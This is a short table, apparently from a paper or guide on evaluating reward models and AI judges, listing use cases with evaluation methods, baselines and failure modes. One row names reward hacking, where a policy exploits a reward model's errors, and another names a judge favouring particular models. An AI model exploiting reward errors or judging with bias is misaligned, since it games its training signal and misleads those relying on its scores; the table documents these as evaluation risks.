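| Best-of-N sampling with a reward model | Best-of-K on responses from the language model in use, or one correct response among N | Share of correct responses, or 1/N | The benchmark covers different skills |
| Best-of-N sampling with an AI judge | Every pair in both orders, or separate ratings | Average quality of a randomly chosen response | The greedy response or a majority vote does better |
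| Reinforcement learning | Pairs of the policy's own responses, alongside a check of reward variance | 50% for pairs; none for variance | The reward model doesn't suit the policy, or the policy exploits its errors |
| Ranking language models | Pairs in both orders, with half a point for conflicting verdicts | 50% for pairs; 0 for rank correlation | The judge favours particular models |
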